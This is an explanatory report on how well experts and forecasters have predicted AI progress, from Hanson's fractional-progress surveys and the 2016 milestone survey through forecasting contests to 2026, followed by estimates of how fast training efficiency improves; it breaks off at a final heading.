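Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked experts how far their fields had come to avoid using benchmarks. In August 2012 he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI, where the demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video.

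In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his part of the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. Others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. Until 2017, he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question. These are the answers closest to the abilities considered here, plus two on constraint problems, which require a solution that obeys many rules at once, such as a timetable with no clashes.

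| Subfield | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None noticed |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None noticed |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not recorded |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower |
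| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level 20 years earlier | Not recorded |

Hanson asked people to judge their field as they had conceived it twenty years before. With hindsight, people can redefine a field to include only the parts that went well. For example, a translation researcher in 2012 could define the field as getting the gist of web pages and report great success, although the goal in 1992 had been to replace human translators. Keeping the old definition removes this bias, which is also why an old forecast has to be judged by its original criteria.

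The list is weaker evidence about visual recognition than it looks, because nobody on it gave an estimate for machine vision. Hanson describes Meese as someone who studies early vision in humans, so Meese's 5% may be an estimate of how well scientists understand human sight. Nobody gave an estimate for machine learning as a whole either.

### From a fraction to a date

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in N years and keeps the same speed, the whole journey takes N/f years. The time left is:

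$$\frac{N}{f} - N$$

If the answer is that a field has come 5% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, then at the same rate the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years, which leaves 380. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, 20% leaves 80, and 1% leaves 1,980. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied this formula to two surveys and counted the remaining years from 2020. For an answer of 5% given in 2012, it also subtracted the eight years in between, which leaves 400 − 20 − 8 = 372 years. The median for Hanson's experts was also 372 years.

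The other set of answers came from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their area. It then asked them to consider the distance between where the area was when they started and where software would have roughly human-level ability at the tasks studied there, and to say what fraction of that distance the area had covered so far. It also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in the area.

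| Who answered | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (about 15) | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area (8) | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38) | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69) | 24 | 2044 |

Small differences between answers can produce these huge gaps. If someone with 20 years' experience answered 5% in 2016, the implied date would be 376 years after 2020, but an answer of 12% would make it only about 143 years. For someone with ten years' experience, an answer of 20% would make it 36 years. Experts asked at a conference are likely to give round numbers, and dividing by a small fraction magnifies any vagueness in it. For someone with 20 years' experience, the difference between answering 5% and 8% moves the date by 150 years.

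Such answers may be more reliable than direct guesses at the date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson argued that people think about "AI in general" too abstractly and forget the messy details. Someone who has spent 20 years on one problem remembers the obstacles that remain. Direct guesses also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, people who were asked when machines could do every task gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance. People who were first asked about particular occupations, and then about the automation of all of them, gave 90 years, even though being able to do every task should include being able to do every job.

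That is a good reason to distrust the guesses. But experts who can describe the past accurately may still have no idea how fast their field will progress over the next 20 years.

### Testing the premises

The formula assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, but that speed depends on the scale used to measure progress. Imagine a field in which machines made 32 errors per hundred tries twenty years ago and make 16 now, while people make 1. If progress is measured by the number of errors, machines have made 16 of the 31 reductions needed to match people, or 52%, and the formula gives 19 more years. If it is measured by halvings of the error rate, they have completed one of the five needed, or 20%, and the formula gives 80 more years. Two experts could give these answers from the same record without either making a mistake. Hanson did not ask his experts which scale they were using.

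Experts often reported that progress was accelerating. In the 2016 survey, 67% said this of their subfield. In Hanson's list, the three answers that reported no change all date from 2012, while the four that reported acceleration date from 2014 or later. Readers could easily miss these later answers because the introduction to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still mentions only one expert who noticed acceleration, although the table below it now lists four.

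Acceleration makes an enormous difference. If the speed doubles every d years, the time left becomes:

$$d \log_2\left(1 + \frac{2^{N/d} - 1}{f}\right) - N$$

If a field has come 5% of the way in 20 years, the rest would take 380 years at a constant speed. It would take 68 years if the speed doubled every 20 years, and 21 if it doubled every five. The surveys asked whether progress had sped up but not by how much, so nobody can use the answers to choose between 68 and 21 years.

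The formula also needs a known end point. Faltings said that constraint satisfaction had passed human level two decades earlier, and Kautz agreed that it was at human level then and had since gone beyond it. Yet Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put progress at 10% and slowing. They may have been thinking of different tasks, such as solving a puzzle already written out and working out the constraints in a messy real situation. A percentage does not mean much if experts in neighbouring areas can disagree about whether the field has already reached the end point.

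AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It left out subfields that had already covered 100% or more of the distance, because it wanted to estimate how long the unfinished ones would take. But a general model can improve at language, vision and reasoning together, so the subfields may not have to finish one by one.

Hanson asked people he happened to meet, usually one or two per subfield, so his sample may not be representative. He required 20 years' experience, which meant that they knew the obstacles. But this may also have skewed the sample toward the slowest problems, since researchers tend to leave a problem once someone has solved it. The 2016 survey was larger but covered only machine-learning researchers, and none of them answered for analogy or knowledge representation. Its median for people with 20 years' experience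 comes from only eight answers.

AI Impacts suggests that newer researchers may have given shorter times because most of the progress was recent, or because newcomers overrate what they have seen. Reports of acceleration from Hanson's later experts support the idea that progress was faster in the years just before 2016.

### What has happened since

Cardie's estimate of 20% implied that language processing would cover about another 10% of the distance per decade and reach human level in 2093. By 2023, language models were passing bar exams and writing essays, which is much more than another tenth of the way from the systems of 1993 to a human reader. Mitchell's estimate of 5% implied that analogical reasoning would cover only about another 3.5% by 2026. This was also far too slow, since later models did well on many analogy puzzles and GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

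Measurements from recent years also contradict the idea that AI progresses at a constant speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a straight line or a faster curve better predicted later results on four measures. Three showed acceleration, and on those three, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

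The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Lewis adds that designers choose benchmarks that distinguish between the models available at the time, so the trends in several measures may change at the same time for reasons that have little to do with the models. The measures are therefore good evidence of acceleration in some kinds of reasoning and coding, but they cannot show that grasping or seeing has sped up.

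Hanson's experts may still have been right about the years from 1992 to 2012. In the 2019 conversation, Hanson accepted that past rates of progress stop being relevant if the "regime" changes, meaning the field's kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. But he thought the boom at the time looked much like earlier ones. The tools for language did change, and he could not have learned from a survey about the previous 20 years how much difference general models would make.

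## Scoring the forecasts of 2016 to 2026

Hanson's experts looked back over twenty years, and other people used their answers to predict dates. Since 2016, surveys and contests have collected predictions directly, usually with probabilities, and many of the deadlines have now passed.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the best scores on three benchmarks in December. For each benchmark, they give the probability that the score will pass 80% and a 90% credible interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the score.

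| Benchmark | Chance of passing 80% | 90% credible interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78 to 95 | 88 |
| B | 60% | 65 to 92 | 74 |
| C | 20% | 50 to 88 | 91 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Benchmarks A and C passed 80% and B did not, so the forecaster's score is:

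$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.6-0)^2 + (0.2-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.01 + 0.36 + 0.64}{3} \approx 0.34$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The forecaster could have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from benchmark C, because squaring the differences penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Two of the three intervals contain the result. A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 90% intervals contain the result nine times out of ten in the long run, would still miss at least once in three tries 27% of the time, so one miss proves little. The width of the intervals also matters, because an interval from 0 to 100 always contains the result but is uninformative.

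Brier scores also depend on how predictable the events are. Someone who forecasts the weather in the Sahara will usually score better than someone who forecasts it in Scotland, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers also covered 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers took part, 21% of those contacted, and that at least 24 considered each milestone. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

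Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year that a lab might need, Levermore used the probabilities that the researchers had given for the first five and a half years. They had expected labs to reach about nine milestones, and Levermore judged that labs had reached ten. The Brier score was 0.21. Grouping the verdicts by the probability that the researchers gave makes the forecasts look well calibrated:

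| Chance the researchers gave | Number of milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore then tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. If AI had generally been slower than they expected, moving all their dates later would have improved the score. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. So on this list, AI progress was neither faster nor slower than expected.

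The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Their forecasts scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.22 they would have scored by giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes. Levermore reassigned their forecasts to the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31. That single shuffle exaggerates how much the researchers knew about the order, because the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

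Progress was faster than the forecasters expected in text and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. Labs met six milestones that had been given less than a 50% chance, including writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions and transcribing speech in noisy places. They had not met four that had been given at least a 50% chance, three involving video games and one involving laundry. Labs may have missed some of the game milestones through lack of interest rather than lack of ability. For example, a lab that could beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds might not bother to do so. Levermore could count only what labs had made public, although the survey's definition covered anything they could have done.

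Levermore also had to make some debatable judgements, and put the true number of milestones met between 7 and 15. The timing mattered too, because the verdicts appeared two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and one of them was that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks.

### Milestones that fell due by 2026

Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a median forecast date of mid-2026, ten years after the survey. If the forecasts were well calibrated, labs should have met seven or eight of these by now. Levermore counted six in February 2023, so two more in the next three years would be enough to show that the researchers were not too optimistic about this group.

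Some researchers were asked for the year in which each milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and their answers put 28 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Others were asked for the chance that a milestone would be reached within ten years, and they tended to give more cautious answers. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, for example, the first group's median answer was ten years, but the second group gave only a 27.5% chance of it within ten years. When Grace and colleagues combined both groups' answers, the number of milestones expected within ten years fell to 20. The claim that the researchers expected nearly everything on the list by 2026 therefore relies on one wording of the question.

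Three of the milestones bear on vision, space and meaning:

| Milestone | Median wait, first group | Median wait, both groups | Verdict in February 2023 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 10 years | 11.6 years | Met | Met |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 years | 8 years | Not met | Almost certainly met |
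| Translate speech in a language new to the system | 10 years | 10 years | Not met | Not demonstrated |

Levermore labeled the video milestone "Generate video from a photograph", but the survey described a harder task, in which a system would watch a short video of a scene and build a 3D model good enough to produce a realistic video from a substantially different angle. One example was a walk through a house along a very different path. Both tasks are now feasible. The survey asked for a realistic video and did not require every hidden detail to be correct, though a strict judge might object that the system has to invent any wall the first video did not show. If Levermore's verdict was right, this milestone arrived at least three years before its median date.

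The translation milestone only required a system to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Today's leading language models still make mistakes with jokes, slang and long novels, but an unskilled translator would too. The milestone was forecast for 2023 or 2024, and systems probably reached it close to then. A more exact date is hard to give because researchers usually compare machines with professional translators.

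The new-language milestone is the hardest of the three to judge. It requires a system to learn to translate speech in a new language using only an unlimited supply of films subtitled in that language, although the system can train on other languages in the normal way. Large models have probably already trained on any language with that many subtitled films. To run the test, a lab would have to keep a language such as Finnish out of a model's training data and then show the model subtitled Finnish films. That might well work, but labs have little commercial reason to try it. The milestone remains unmet by Levermore's standard of public achievement, but nobody can be sure whether it has been met by the survey's own standard, which is feasibility.

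### How researchers changed their minds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The third round had 2,778 respondents and took place after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these combined forecasts for all three rounds:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
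| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Other ways of combining the 2016 answers put that date at 2056 or 2057. Of the 32 milestone dates, 21 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 moved later. On average, they moved one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the average wait shortened by about two years.

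Changes like these are indirect evidence of surprise, because people who had foreseen the progress of 2023 would have had little reason to change their dates. But the 10% date was later in 2023 than in 2016, so the researchers thought a very early arrival was less likely, even though they had moved the middle of their forecast earlier. Their opinions were also less firm than they appear in the table. In 2023, people asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task said in 17 years, while people asked for probabilities gave answers that implied 34 years.

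### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's contest, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, had questions about three other benchmarks, two of them in vision. It opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, with 60 to 70 participants and a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark. These are the forecasts and results for 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
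|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered slightly to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions unrelated, two or more results would have fallen outside them only about 5% of the time. But a better language model tends to do better on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they would be if the questions were unrelated.

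The MATH result also only just counted, because Google published it on the day of the deadline, 30 June. The best score a day earlier was about 7%, below the forecasters' 12.7%, so anyone judging the contest then would have concluded that AI progress in mathematics was slightly slower than expected.

However, the forecasters' predictions for later years were also much too low. In 2021 they expected 21% on MATH by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. AI nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early. The small prize pool was not the only problem. Steinhardt paid a separate team with a strong record about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then.

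On the adversarial benchmark, progress was slower than expected. An AI system could be improving quickly on ordinary tasks while remaining easy to fool.

By June 2023 the best score was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Both results fell near the middle of the ranges Steinhardt had given in his own forecasts. He had estimated how much each likely improvement, such as larger models or better prompts, would add to the MATH score. He thought these could easily add 14 points in total, and the score rose by 19. Hypermind's forecasters had adjusted less. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, even though combining two published methods should already have given about 74%.

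The last two years of the contest are harder to score. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excluded models trained specifically on the benchmark's data but allowed unreleased ones. On the MATH question, commenters disagreed about whether to count a version of GPT-4 that scored 84.3% in August 2023, because it could write and run code and the human contests that supplied the problems ban calculators. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was still unresolved in October 2025. Steinhardt's scoring for 2023 left out the two vision benchmarks, so the contest has vision results only for its first year.

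### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters in 2022 to predict outcomes in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

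| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both far worse than answering 50% every time. This scoring is harsh because the four results all concern language and mathematics and depended on the same family of models. Someone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve would have got all four wrong for that one reason.

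The forecasters expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the experts' advantage on AI seems to come from knowing the subject.

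Individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. On the MATH benchmark, however, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

### The survey of 2025

By the start of 2025, forecasters had seen several years of language models beating predictions. The research group AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

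| Benchmark | Task | Best score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

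On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, within 13 points on two more and 20 points too low on Cybench. The forecasters expected too much only on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. Some forecasters had reasoned that scores tend to climb quickly past the halfway point, and others that companies were working hard to do well on that test. Both were true, but the score still stayed below 88%.

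The forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made that half less likely to be surprised by rapid progress. Some forecasters also had a much better starting point because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, so the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of that month.

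Even so, the same people underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion.

Bolder forecasters expected too much of 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which machines take over AI research within a few years, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project's own review of the scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded that AI had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace on the measures it could quantify. *2025 in AI predictions* covered a wider collection of public statements and found that most of them had also overestimated AI. Its author points out that people who expect a lot from the near future are more likely to make striking predictions about it.

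### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 have a deadline of 31 December, so nobody can score them fully yet, but some forecasters have already changed their minds. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's measure of task length at the end of the year. The best model at the time could manage about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that by early March she already considered the 24-hour forecast too low. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports faster progress in coding than its forecasters had expected.

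Cotra also made ten predictions about less standard tasks, two in each of five areas. She gave one task in each pair about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets out how they stood on 13 August:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player who has had 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
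| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably met | Make a ten-hour game as good as an acclaimed one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal would publish | Unclear |

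Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December. By mid-August it had reached three, two more were in doubt, and over four months remained. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and that the biggest surprise was in mathematics. By then AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, and computers had checked the proofs. The journal paper milestone was in doubt because it was unclear whether a system could also explain its result well enough.

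These verdicts depend partly on opinion. Cotra used two AI models to help her assess the evidence, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that an AI had probably organised one without anyone reporting it, and the other answered that it had not happened. Cotra agreed with the second but marked the prediction as unclear.

### What the contests did not ask

The contests of 2021 to 2025 are much better evidence about mathematics and programming than about the abilities considered here. None of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tests visual recognition or spatial reasoning on its own, although OSWorld requires a system to find its way around a screen. The tournament's four AI results do not isolate these abilities either. None of the questions tested whether a system could distinguish between semantic relations, such as "part of" and "kind of", or "cause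 of" and "opposite of". Translation and reading tests depend on such knowledge, but a good score on them does not show how much of it a system has.

On the few questions about vision, forecasters made small errors in both directions. In Steinhardt's contest, their forecast was 2.3 points too low for video recognition and 3.8 points too high for altered images. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. One was about PASCAL-Context, a benchmark in which systems label every region of a photograph. Forecasters also came close here, expecting a best score of about 59% in June 2021 when the result was 60.5%. They may have done well partly because these scores were changing slowly, which makes almost any forecast look good. A July 2021 analysis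 of 64 resolved questions about AI found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias.

The 2016 survey covered a wider range of tasks. Levermore judged that by 2023 AI could group pictures of unfamiliar objects, one of the survey's milestones, but could not meet another, recognising an object after seeing it once. Physical tasks such as folding laundry and assembling LEGO were also still unmet in 2023. This mixture helps to explain why the survey's forecasts look balanced while the later contests produced such large surprises. Scoring only the text and coding milestones would have made the researchers seem too pessimistic, and scoring only the games and robotics milestones would have made them seem too optimistic.

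Contest organisers also favour tasks with a clear score, because they need an answer that everyone will accept. Cotra says that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them easier for AI too. A company can train a model on thousands of mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers. Training a model to plan wedding seating in the same way would require holding thousands of weddings to see which plans worked.

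## Learning: how much computation a given result takes

A company can improve its model's mathematics by buying more computation or by finding a training method that achieves more with the same computation. A benchmark score does not show which it did. To measure the methods alone, researchers fix a result, such as 80% accuracy on a certain test, and track how much computation it takes to train a system that reaches it. They count floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, so cheaper or faster chips do not change the count. The less computation a training method needs to reach the fixed result, the higher its algorithmic efficiency.

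Researchers often express progress as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the required computation to fall by half. With a halving time of *h* months, efficiency grows each year by a factor of:

$$2^{12/h}$$

If the computation needed for a given result halves every 16 months, training becomes about 1.7 times (2^0.75) as efficient each year. If it halves every 8 months, the yearly gain is about 2.8 times (2^1.5). After ten years, training would be about 180 times as efficient at the slower rate and about 33,000 times as efficient at the faster one.

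### Matching a 2012 image classifier

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and counted the operations this took. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, matched this with 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as much arithmetic per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimated that hardware became 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

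The 44-fold gain depends on some small choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly the later networks adjust their weights, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

They found almost the same halving time, 17 months, for a harder image-recognition target. Translation improved much faster, with a 2017 network matching one from 2014 using 61 times less computation, a halving time of six months. They suspected that even the 44-fold gain for images was an underestimate, because this kind of measurement can start only once somebody has reached the result. The methods of 2011 might have needed an enormous amount of computation to match AlexNet, and the figure doesn't include the improvement from those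 methods to AlexNet.

### Estimating the rate for language models

Anson Ho, who later led the work on placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, studied language models with a different method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The measure was loss, a penalty for predicting the next word badly. They fitted a formula of this form:

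$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights in the model, *D* the amount of training text and *Y* the year of publication. The other letters are constants, most of which the researchers estimated from the data. Without the exponential terms, the formula gives a lower loss for bigger models and more text. The exponential terms let a newer model perform as if it were bigger and had been trained on more text than it was. The halving time is (α/*a*) ln 2 for model size and (β/*b*) ln 2 for text. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two reductions multiply. If model size and text each had a halving time of 16 months, the halving time for computation would be 8 months.

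Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. At the central rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000 times, but they did not observe a gain that large anywhere in their data. The physical computation used for the largest models grew about a million times over the same years. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better methods.

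Parker Whitfill, another researcher, objected that the formula treats all labs' methods as equally good at any one time. If the labs with the largest budgets also had the best methods, the formula could fail to separate the effects of the two. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and wrote that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. Taken literally, that would reduce a gain of 3 times a year to 13% a year. But Whitfill and two colleagues later also estimated a gain of about 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

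### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed its improvements to see how much each contributed. Most cut computation by less than half. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, so a transformer with all the improvements should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. It was only 7.9 times as efficient, because some improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

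They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Continuing that trend to the computation of a typical notable model of 2023, far less than the largest models used, gave three factors:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with the transformer;
- 3.7 times from a better balance between enlarging the model and adding training text;
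- 2.6 times from everything else they counted.

These factors multiply to about 3,360, or a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023. The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. However, the factor of 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of such a 2023 model. A small error in the trend could change it a great deal.

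If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from spending more on training. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer and companies had only trained larger ones. Efficiency would still have risen every year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's lead grows with scale, but it would not have risen relative to an earlier transformer. For one such series of models, they calculated a gain of 63% a year against the LSTM and zero against an ordinary transformer. An efficiency figure therefore needs a stated baseline as well as a fixed result.

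### The newest estimates

In February 2026, Ho's best guess for Epoch AI was that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This estimate is higher than his 2024 one partly because it includes post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text. Ho also thinks that much of the gain comes from better data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word.

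MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure, for the computation needed to reach a level that some earlier model has already reached. Epoch AI lists its author's overall guess as 20× per year. Matching an earlier model can take much less computation than being first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training computation. If researchers count only the small model's training, the result looks like a huge gain in efficiency, even though someone had to train the large model first.

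The lowest recent estimate is a gain of 1.6 times a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 if better use of data is included. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, based it on the original GPT-2 and the records of a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead tracked the price of running a finished model. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year, or about 3 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

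| Estimate | Fixed result | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Text prediction by a small model, 2019–2026 | 1.6, or about 2.2 with data |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction at the scale of a typical notable 2023 model | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, cost of running the model | About 3 |
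| Epoch AI | Overall capability, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | A capability level that others have reached | 60 |

Some of the agreement in the middle of this range is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but one is for training, one is for running a finished model, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found that published rates differed by a factor of ten, and that this disagreement was the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips.

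### Cotra's 30% a year

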